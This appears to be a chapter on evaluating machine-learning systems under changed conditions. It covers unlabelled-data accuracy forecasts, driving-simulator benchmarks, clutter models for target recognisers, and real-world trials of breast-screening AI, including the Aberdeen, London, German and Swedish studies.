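Labelling new cases can take a great deal of expert time, but unlabelled ones are often easy to collect. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate *a* and *b* from unlabelled cases:

1. Train several neural networks on the same data, or save one network at several stages of its training.
2. For each pair of networks, calculate how often both give the same answer, once on the old data and once on unlabelled cases from the new setting.
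3. Apply the probit to these agreement rates and fit a line, which gives *a* and *b*.
4. If the points lie close to the line, put each network's old accuracy into the formula to forecast its new accuracy.

The method works because the line for agreement is often almost the same as the line for accuracy. For the new ImageNet-style photographs, the agreement line had *a* = 0.972 and *b* = −0.274, and the accuracy line had *a* = 0.946 and *b* = −0.309. For a network that scored 80% on ImageNet, the agreement line gives 71% on the new photographs and the accuracy line gives 69%. Baek and colleagues call the match unintuitive and found it in neural networks but not in other kinds of model.

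### Average thresholded confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method that needs only one model:

1. Run the model on labelled cases from the old setting and record its confidence in each answer.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy.
3. Run the model on unlabelled cases from the new setting. The share above the same threshold is the forecast.

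Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 old cases right, and 900 of its answers have a confidence above 0.7. If only 720 of 1,000 new answers exceed 0.7, the forecast accuracy is 72%. The method assumes only that the number of answers above 0.7 matches the number of correct answers, not that they are the same answers.

Baek and colleagues compared the two methods on the same models. The table shows the average gap between forecast and true accuracy, in percentage points. The agreement figures come from a more accurate version of the method, which also uses each network's own agreement with the others.

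| Change of setting | Agreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet-style photographs | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Small photographs with artificial fog | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Satellite images from later years | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Camera traps at new locations | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 5.5 | 11.9 |

On the eight datasets where accuracy followed a linear trend, the agreement method's average error ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 points. The paper's introduction puts the error at 2 points or less, but its detailed results don't support that. Both methods did much worse on new camera locations and a new hospital, which are closer to the cases in the earlier sections. These figures are averages over many models, so the error for any one model could be larger.

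With the agreement method, a developer can see a warning sign without any labels. In both difficult settings, the agreement rates were scattered instead of lying on a line.

Garg and colleagues found a similar range in their own tests. Thresholded confidence was off by an average of 0.8 points for natural changes to ImageNet and 7.1 for identifying toxic online comments. Its average error was 6.6 to 18.3 points when the new pictures showed subtypes missing from training, for example if a model had to recognise dogs of breeds it had never seen. Averaging the model's confidence did worse, with errors of 22 to 30 points on the missing subtypes.

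### Confident mistakes

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind can work for every change. If more eggs at a new packing station appear cracked, they may have real cracks or hairs that look exactly like cracks. The model's accuracy would differ between the two cases even though the photographs would be the same, so any forecast from unlabelled photographs depends on assuming one explanation or the other.

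Shortcuts can defeat both methods. If five networks have all learned to use blue trays as a sign of cracked eggs, all five will classify nearly every egg on a grey belt as sound. Because they agree almost perfectly, the agreement method will forecast little or no loss, and so will thresholded confidence if the networks are also confident. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), a study of language models, notes that many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs fail on a strong shortcut because the model remains highly confident in its wrong answer. A forecast based on confidence could be misleading for a system like the experimental Air Force target recogniser, which was 90% confident when it was right about 25% of the time.

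A shortcut doesn't always cause this failure. Garg and colleagues analysed a simple model with one reliable cue and one shortcut. Thresholded confidence predicted accuracy correctly however much the shortcut weakened, but it overestimated accuracy when the strongest examples of the reliable cue disappeared. Clutter may often remove those examples, as when dirt leaves only part of a crack visible.

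### Artificial corruptions

ImageNet-C is a set of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other faults. CIFAR-10-C is a similar set made from small photographs in ten classes. These tests take little work to make because the original labels stay valid, as when artificial fog is added to a photograph of a dog.

The results can depend on technical details of the corruption. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to each pixel, a line fitted the results poorly, with an R² of 0.44. When they added noise of similar strength in which pixels varied together as they do in real photographs, R² rose to 0.93. A developer's choice of noise test might therefore affect whether they conclude that better models also cope better with noise.

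The size of the drop is even harder to interpret, because the tester decides how much fog to add. A 10-point drop in artificial fog predicts a 10-point drop on a foggy road only if the artificial and real fog are equally hard for the model. Noise and blur also leave the object, viewpoint and background unchanged, so they can't show that a model has learned the background of a particular camera trap.

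Progress on artificial tests can also greatly overstate progress on natural ones, as it did with Gairola and colleagues' generated scenes.

Artificial changes to test data are more informative when they copy something that will happen in use, like the repeated compression that defeated the WaveRep deepfake detector. Even then, the test reveals a weakness but doesn't predict the overall score, which also depends on how many clips people repost and how often.

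### Recorded driving and simulated driving

Testers can evaluate a driving system on recordings by comparing its steering with what a human or expert program did. But on a road, each steering decision changes what the car's cameras see next, so small errors can build up. A car that points 1° to the left for 100 metres drifts about 1.7 metres sideways, while one that alternates between 1° left and 1° right stays near the middle of its lane, although its average error is the same size.

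In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to steer a car in CARLA, a driving simulator, and saved each at several stages of training. They compared each saved version's steering error on recorded data with how often it reached its destination in a simulated town not used in training. Among the half with the lowest errors, the correlation between steering error and success had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 would be perfect.

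In one pair of models with similar average steering errors, one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The model that crashed made a large, brief error at a turn, which barely affected its average.

Better recordings made the test more useful. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included deliberate steering disturbances and the expert's recovery from them, and to 0.77 when they included views from cameras pointing left and right, which show how the road looks when the car is pointing the wrong way. Changing the measure of error also helped. Codevilla and colleagues made 12 comparisons between versions of a model. The version with the lowest average squared error, the usual measure, drove best in 6 of them. The version whose errors were least often large relative to the correct steering angle drove best in 10.

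A larger benchmark, nuPlan, uses 1,300 hours of real driving to test planners, the software that chooses a car's path. *NuPlan* (2021) describes its main types of test. The open-loop test compares the planner's proposed path with the human driver's. In the closed-loop tests, the planner controls a simulated car, while the other cars either repeat their recorded movements or react to it.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that planners with higher open-loop scores tended to have lower closed-loop scores. Both scores go up to 100, and the closed-loop scores below come from simulations with reactive traffic.

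| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| The human driver's recorded path | – | 100 | 80 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of these planners, even though its only inputs were the car's own motion and the centre line of its route. Because a planner with no information about other cars can get the best score, the score is a poor guide to safe driving. In closed-loop tests, PDM-Open's small errors accumulated and could take the car off the road.

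Dauner and colleagues also built a hybrid planner that scored 84 and 92. It used rules for the first two seconds of each path and added learned corrections after that. The simulated car followed only the first two seconds before the planner updated its path, so the corrections could raise the open-loop score without affecting the driving.

The closed-loop scores also have problems. The human driver's path scored 14 points lower when the simulated cars reacted (80) than when they repeated their recorded movements (94). *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) notes that the reacting cars follow rules similar to IDM's, which may give IDM an unfair advantage. PDM-Closed chose its paths using a score very similar to the benchmark's.

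The simulator also gave every planner the correct position of every object, so nuPlan tests decisions without visual clutter. A Waymo car that failed to recognise a construction zone on a real freeway might drive perfectly in such a test, because the simulator would supply the position of each cone.

Neither Codevilla's nor Dauner's study compared a simulator with real roads. Codevilla and colleagues expected steering error to be weakly linked to driving quality on real roads too, but were unsure whether their detailed results would carry over. To learn how far to trust a simulator, a developer would need to run the same software through matching situations in the simulator and on the road. Waymo used simulations before opening its freeway service but published no such comparison for lane closures.

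### Measuring clutter in advance

Military researchers have tried to use measurements of a scene to forecast how well a target recogniser will work there. Dudgeon (1998), in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, reviewed attempts to do this for radar at Lincoln Laboratory. Many treated the background as random variation with known statistics. This approach works fairly well for ground that looks much the same throughout, such as an open field. Dudgeon judged it generally inadequate for complex scenes with many man-made objects, where a forecast would be most useful.

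How much an object interferes also depends on the recogniser. Lanterman, O'Sullivan and Miller (1999), in *Kullback-Leibler distances for quantifying clutter and models*, studied infrared systems that match an image to a model of the scene. They measured clutter by how far it moved the true probabilities away from those the system assumed. An object that hid part of a vehicle, such as a tree, was not a fundamental problem if the system had an accurate model of that object, but performance could fall if it had none.

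Ralph, Eaton and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation Testbed for ATD Performance Prediction (ETAPP)*, tested this kind of forecast on 80 infrared images. One of their measures slides a target-sized box over the image and compares the pixel at its centre, *b*, with the average brightness in the box, *B*:

clutter = √(average of (b − B)²)

Other measures covered edges, contrast and how closely the background resembled the target. The researchers then fitted formulas linking these measures to the results of two detectors. The detectors were GENIE Pro, which learns from examples, and eCognition, which follows rules that an expert writes.

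| Result to predict | GENIE Pro, image measures only (R²) | GENIE Pro, with distance from training images (R²) | eCognition, with distance from training images (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of targets found | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| False alarms per image | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Combined score | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

For GENIE Pro, knowing how far each image's measurements were from those of the training images helped a great deal in predicting the loss. Clutter and this distance together predicted it better than clutter alone.

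These figures are probably too optimistic as forecasts. Ralph and colleagues selected the most useful measures from a long list and reported how well the formulas fitted the same 80 images, not new ones. The best formula, with an R² of 0.80, also used the target's size in pixels and its similarity to the background. Measuring either one requires knowing where the target is, which the army would not know when searching new territory.

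The two detectors had similar overall results but failed on different images, and the best formulas for them used different measures. Ralph and colleagues concluded that a single formula was unlikely to work for all detectors. This conclusion fits Rasouli and colleagues' results with robot arms.

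## Trials in the place of use

Forecasts from test data and simulation depend on assumptions about the new setting, for example that a model's confidence will still match its accuracy there. A trial in the setting itself needs fewer assumptions, because the equipment, staff and clutter are real. The table compares five kinds of trial.

| Trial | What it can detect | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
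| Local retrospective test (the site's own stored cases) | A misplaced threshold, trouble with local equipment | Later equipment changes, live faults, staff reactions | Collecting past cases with known outcomes |
| Silent trial (live cases, outputs hidden) | Changes since the stored cases, connection faults | Staff reactions, whether flags that nobody followed up were right | Connecting the software, waiting for outcomes |
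| Staged release (few cases or limited powers at first) | Staff reactions, fairly common errors | Rare errors, what would have happened without the system | Some people bear the risk |
| Randomised trial | The effect on outcomes | Rare harms, other sites, later versions | Years of work and many participants |
| Military operational test (ordinary units, realistic conditions) | Whether troops can do their job with the system | Terrain and enemy tactics that nobody staged | Crews, aircraft, test ranges and labelled data |

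Breast screening is the best field for comparing these kinds of trial, because researchers there have run all of them except the military kind and often had predictions from earlier tests on stored scans.

### Three rates in breast screening

In much of Europe, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), and a further review, called arbitration, settles disagreements. The recall rate is the share of women called back for more tests. The detection rate is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened.

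Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between a clear screen and the next scheduled one. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Detecting more cancers does not always help patients, because some of the extra cancers would never have caused harm and the next screen would have caught others in time. A fall in interval cancers is better evidence that earlier detection helped, but it takes two or three years to measure.

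### Older computer-aided detection

In the late 1990s, radiologists began using software to mark suspicious spots on mammograms. Researchers often tested this computer-aided detection (CAD) in reader studies, in which radiologists read the same cases with and without it. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes one in which 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that screening had passed as clear. Of the 120 women, 31 later had interval cancers. The radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of their readings of those 31 women with CAD, compared with 32.2% without it. They also recalled more of the healthy women with CAD, 23.9% compared with 16.9%.

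The gain in detection nearly disappeared in practice. Fenton, Taplin and Carney found that clinics that introduced CAD went from detecting 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms to 4.20, a difference well within chance. Across all the clinics, AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. The data covered 222,135 women at 43 American facilities from 1998 to 2003, according to Imaging Technology News (2007).

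*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) covered a later period and also found no benefit from CAD. Among 323,973 women, sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost identical, according to the summary in *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*.

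In the reader study, the software had marked at least one spot on the mammograms of 73 of the 89 healthy women, a warning sign for routine screening. About a quarter of the women in the study had cancer, so a mark was often worth a second look. In a routine screening of 1,000 women, five of them with cancer, the software would mark about 816 healthy women at the same rate, which could lead radiologists to ignore the marks.

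Neither American study assigned CAD at random, so clinics that used it may have differed from those that didn't. But a gain as large as the one in the reader study would probably have shown up at least partly in samples of this size.

### Stored scans from one clinic

Newer systems use deep learning and are much more accurate, but a threshold that works in one clinic can fail badly in another. Researchers in Aberdeen, Scotland, ran Mia, a commercial system, on 55,916 past screens from the local service. Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95. But at the threshold its maker had chosen, it would have recalled 47.7% of them, compared with 5.0% in normal practice. The maker had never evaluated Mia on that model of mammography machine.

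The maker then used about 16,000 of the screens to set a local threshold, which exposed a second problem. On four machines, Mia's recall rate jumped on dates that matched an update to the machine's software. Its monthly rate was 8–13% before the update and 24–39% after. Mia itself had not changed, and the first human reader's recall rate barely moved.

With a separate threshold for each version of the machine software, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of the remaining women and found 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found. The first reader recalled 5.4% and found 86.1%.

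This forecast held up when Mia went live at the same service in 2023. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, report that it flagged 14.6% of women, using thresholds from the stored scans. They paused all changes to the mammography machines during the study because of the earlier results. The close match is therefore evidence about a clinic whose equipment stays the same, and clinics can't pause equipment changes indefinitely.

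In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, an AI flagged nearly a third fewer mammograms when each of three devices had its own threshold. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines in the UK and found a wide range of software versions and image settings. A clinic therefore can't safely use another clinic's threshold without checking that their machines match.

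A local retrospective test puts no patient at risk, but it needs records from many past screenings. Mia's maker used 200 confirmed cancers to set the Aberdeen threshold, then 35 more after the software problem was discovered. At eight cancers per 1,000 women, a clinic has to screen 25,000 women to find 200 cancers.

### A silent trial in London

A silent trial can show whether stored scans still resemble current ones. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on the stored mammograms of 115,973 women from five British services. The system detected 54.1% of the cancers diagnosed within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It would have recalled 6.5% of the women, compared with 5.5% for the reader.

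The researchers then ran the system silently for about two months at 12 sites belonging to two of those services, both in London. They had set the thresholds on scans from around 2016, and by late 2023 these thresholds were far too low. In the first two weeks or so, the system flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

The system still ranked cases as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 on both the old and the new scans, so the researchers raised the thresholds. The system then flagged 6.7% of cases at one service and 10.0% at the other. The first reader recalled 4.7% at both services in this period. The researchers aimed to stay within two percentage points of that rate, and they did so only at the service where the system flagged 6.7%.

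Breaking down the results on the stored scans by machine could have helped predict the jump. The system flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model from one manufacturer and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one. Only 4,692 of the women were scanned on the newer model, so it hardly affected the average. Kelly and colleagues think the newer model's later introduction was one cause of the jump, along with changes in the mix of patients.

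Two weeks were enough to reveal the problem because every woman screened counts towards the recall rate, while only those with cancer, fewer than one in a hundred, count towards sensitivity. The London trial included only 73 cancers, and Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150–200 cancers for each group of patients. *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024) reports that human readers recalled 78 women with cancer during an eight-month silent trial of Mia in Birmingham. A silent trial can therefore reveal a large rise in false alarms long before it can reveal a modest rise in missed cancers.

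Silent trials also have trouble establishing which women have cancer. If the system flags a woman whom the human readers clear, she has no biopsy, and the trial counts a false alarm even if she has cancer. Cancers that both the system and the readers miss don't appear until later, so a short silent trial can measure only how many of the cancers found by screening the system also finds. On the stored scans, Google's system found 91.3% of those, but only 54.1% once the researchers included cancers that emerged over the next three years.

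The London trial also revealed practical obstacles. The national screening software could not receive the AI's results automatically, and eight of the nine services the researchers interviewed relied on paper to organise their work. A silent trial would miss other obstacles. In the Thai eye clinics, it would have counted the rejected photographs but not the extra journeys that followed.

### Staged release

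In a staged release, the system affects real decisions, but only a few of them or in a limited way. Suppose a system will make a million decisions a year, and its owner first uses it for 10,000. A fault that affects one decision in 1,000 will appear about ten times, early enough to prevent most of the 1,000 errors that a full release would cause. A fault that affects one in 100,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing. Small releases can also leave out the conditions that cause errors. Waymo carried employees on freeways for nearly two years before it carried the public there, yet all the closed-lane errors in its recalls came later.

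The Aberdeen team let Mia add a review but not remove one. Every woman had the usual double reading, and if Mia flagged someone whom the readers had cleared, they looked at her mammograms again. Mia's mistakes could therefore waste time or cause an unnecessary recall, but they could not deprive a woman of the double reading.

This arrangement also solved much of the silent trial's problem with unconfirmed flags. Among 10,889 women, Mia prompted 1,345 extra reviews, most of which took less than 30 seconds. They led to 55 recalls and detected 11 cancers beyond the 106 found by normal screening. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration, so another look might have found some of them without Mia.

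Live use revealed a fault that no test on stored images could have found. Old code ended a session after 30 minutes without activity, so the images of 4,992 women never reached Mia. Mia also left out 1,260 women whose images fell outside its approved uses. De Vries and colleagues report one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, but only among those whose images Mia read. Averaged over all 17,421 women who attended, the gain was about 0.6 per 1,000.

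The study also estimated that Mia could cut reading work by up to 31% while keeping the extra detections. That figure comes from a simulation in which Mia replaced the second reader for many women. Real readers might become more or less careful if they knew no colleague would check their work.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger deployment in Germany. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. A system called Vara labelled the least suspicious mammograms as normal and issued an alert if a radiologist cleared a mammogram that it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists decided case by case whether to use Vara.

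Radiologists could choose which software to use for each mammogram, which made the results hard to interpret. Some used Vara to read the mammograms labelled normal, then switched to their old software for the rest. Women with cancer were therefore more likely to end up in the comparison group. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to mammograms that could easily have been read in either program.

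| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the apparent gain in detection and changed AI's apparent effect on the recall rate from an increase to a slight decrease. A check with a dummy treatment showed no sign of remaining bias, and several other methods produced similar results. Even so, the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on the statistical model.

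The alerts provide more direct evidence. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of them, and 204 of the women involved had cancer, though the other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in mammograms that Vara had labelled normal.

About 0.6 of the extra 1.0 cancers per 1,000 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never become dangerous. Eisemann and colleagues had no interval-cancer results yet, so they could not tell how much of the extra detection helped patients.

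### The Swedish randomised trial

Random assignment removes the selection problem that PRAIM had to correct. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI-supported group, the AI system Transpara scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

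The interval-cancer results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the recall rates, which cover the first 80,033 women, from *Augmentation or erosion?*

| Measure | With AI | Standard reading |
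|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Recall rate | 2.2% | 2.0% |

The AI also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial is the strongest evidence that a current kind of screening AI works in practice, because it tested the software and the radiologists together.

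The effect on interval cancers is less certain. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly met that test. To have an 80% chance of confirming a real reduction of 12%, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group, about eleven times as many as MASAI had.

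Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, those diagnosed between screens, fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Chance could explain part of the gap. If it doesn't, most of the extra cancers would have been found at a later screen or would never have caused trouble. Finding a cancer one screen earlier may still help, but two years of follow-up is too short to show how much.

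The rise in sensitivity has the same weakness, because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If AI had found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 and left interval cancers at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. So roughly two-thirds of the improvement comes from finding more cancers, whether or not they were dangerous.

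The software tested in MASAI was old by the time the trial's interval-cancer results appeared, almost five years after the first woman joined. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared MASAI's version of Transpara with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the two versions gave it to similar shares of interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). The current version may therefore help to find more cancers than the trial's results suggest, but there is less reason to expect a further fall in interval cancers.

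### Forecasts beside results

MASAI's lead researcher had helped forecast whether AI could reduce interval cancers in the same part of Sweden. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an earlier version of Transpara on the last mammograms read as clear for 429 women who later had interval cancers. The software gave 143 of them its top score. Radiologists could see at least slight signs of cancer in 96 of those 143, and the software had marked the right place in 83 of these, or 19.3% of the 429.

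That forecast assumed a threshold that would flag about 10% of all women, far too many to recall. The possible reduction was 11.2% at a threshold that would flag 4% of women, and 4.7% at one that would flag 1%. The researchers called these estimates theoretical because radiologists might dismiss a correct mark.

| System | Forecast from stored scans | Result in use |
|---|---|---|
| Older CAD | Cancer identified in 42% of readings, up from 32% | 4.20 cancers found per 1,000 mammograms, up from 4.15 |
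| Mia, Aberdeen | 13.0% of women flagged | 14.6% |
| Google's system, London | 6.5% flagged (average of five services) | 11.3% and 12.3%, then 6.7% and 10.0% with new thresholds |
| Vara, Germany | 60% labelled normal, 1.5% given an alert | 56.7% and 1.5% |
| Transpara, Sweden | 5–19% fewer interval cancers | 12% fewer (from 35% fewer to 18% more) |

The forecasts for Mia and Vara were good. Vara's was more impressive because its proportions held across 12 sites and machines from five manufacturers, even though its maker updated the models three times during the study. Google's forecast was based on much older scans, which probably explains part of its failure.

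These forecasts concern how often the software flags a scan, which depends only on the software and the images. The CAD forecast also depended on how radiologists would respond to the marks, and it failed. The Swedish forecast depended on radiologists too. The trial's result was within the predicted range, but the trial was too small to confirm the forecast, since a reduction of 5% or 19% would fit the data equally well.

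McKinney and colleagues at Google published an influential earlier forecast in 2020. According to Lång and colleagues, the Google system reduced false negatives by 9.4% on American data and 2.7% on British data. The London trial used a later version of that system but did not affect any woman's care, so it could not show whether fewer cancers would go undetected.

### How little a clean record proves

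Even a large trial may include no examples of a rare failure. Suppose a system fails at an unknown rate *p*, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a system fails each independent trial with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials drops to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. For example, a system that has completed 3,000 trials without failing could still fail once in every 1,000 trials on average.

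About 53,000 women had AI-supported screening in MASAI. A fault that never occurred among them could still affect up to one woman in about 17,700, or up to 57 women a year in a programme that screens a million annually.

RAND, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. Human drivers in the US were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate gives 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. If one death occurred, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

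Comparing Waymo's total of more than 270 million miles with RAND's similar figure is misleading because Waymo has changed its software many times, and each substantial change weakens the evidence from earlier miles. Waymo's miles also come mostly from city streets.

The rule also assumes that failures are independent, which they often aren't. In Aberdeen, one software update changed the results for every later scan on a machine, so thousands of good results before the update did not show how the system would perform after it.

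Testers can learn faster by looking for a more common event that precedes the rare one, such as entering a closed lane instead of hitting a worker. They can also stage the dangerous condition repeatedly, as IIHS did with its night test. If a car meets a certain kind of lane closure once in 10,000 miles, 3,000 staged closures provide as many encounters as 30 million miles of ordinary driving. Passing all 3,000 would show only that the car fails at fewer than one in 1,000 closures like the staged ones, so the staging has to include the traffic and confusing signs that make real closures difficult.

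### Military operational tests

Military testers traditionally separate developmental tests, which check whether a system meets its technical specification, from operational tests, in which ordinary units use it under realistic conditions. An aircraft's design is largely settled by the time operational tests begin. But AI software may change every few weeks after it enters service, so the version that passed its operational test may soon no longer be in use.

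The US National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study the Air Force requested, found no clear line between developmental and operational testing for AI. The Pentagon's operational test office had issued no formal guidance on testing AI, and the Air Force had no standard process of its own. Projects devised their own tests, which made results hard to compare. The Air Force also had no standard way to measure how well people and AI worked together, one of the main things an operational test should reveal.

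The committee recommended testing throughout a system's life, monitoring it in service and appointing a senior official with authority over AI testing. It also wanted independent teams to attack systems as an enemy might. It warned that AI testing would need much more money and staff than the Air Force had provided.

The National Academies cite a 2023 Pentagon directive that sets testing requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those that use AI. It is less clear how far the directive applies to software that only points out possible targets to an analyst. The Pentagon's AI office has also published testing guides, but in March 2025 the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) was still calling for a testing framework across all the armed services.

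The National Academies describe more extensive testing of Project Maven's models than Manson does in an account of software sent to war before it was ready. Maven's staff tested each model on images that its supplier had never seen, then in a laboratory and on live flights. They had no formal standard for a passing score, and accepted a model when they and its users agreed that it worked well enough.

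In 2019 or 2020, these tests stopped a bad update. A new version of one model scored worse than the version in use, although every earlier update had improved the model. The users needed the update urgently, and the team wondered whether its own test was at fault, but it delayed the release. The supplier turned out to have lost several key data scientists, and their replacements had not tested the new version properly. The supplier fixed the model, and it passed.

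The supplier's own results would not have revealed this, which is a strong reason to run independent tests on hidden data. But if the hidden images came from the same regions as the training images, the test could expose a careless update without showing how the model would perform in Ukrainian snow.
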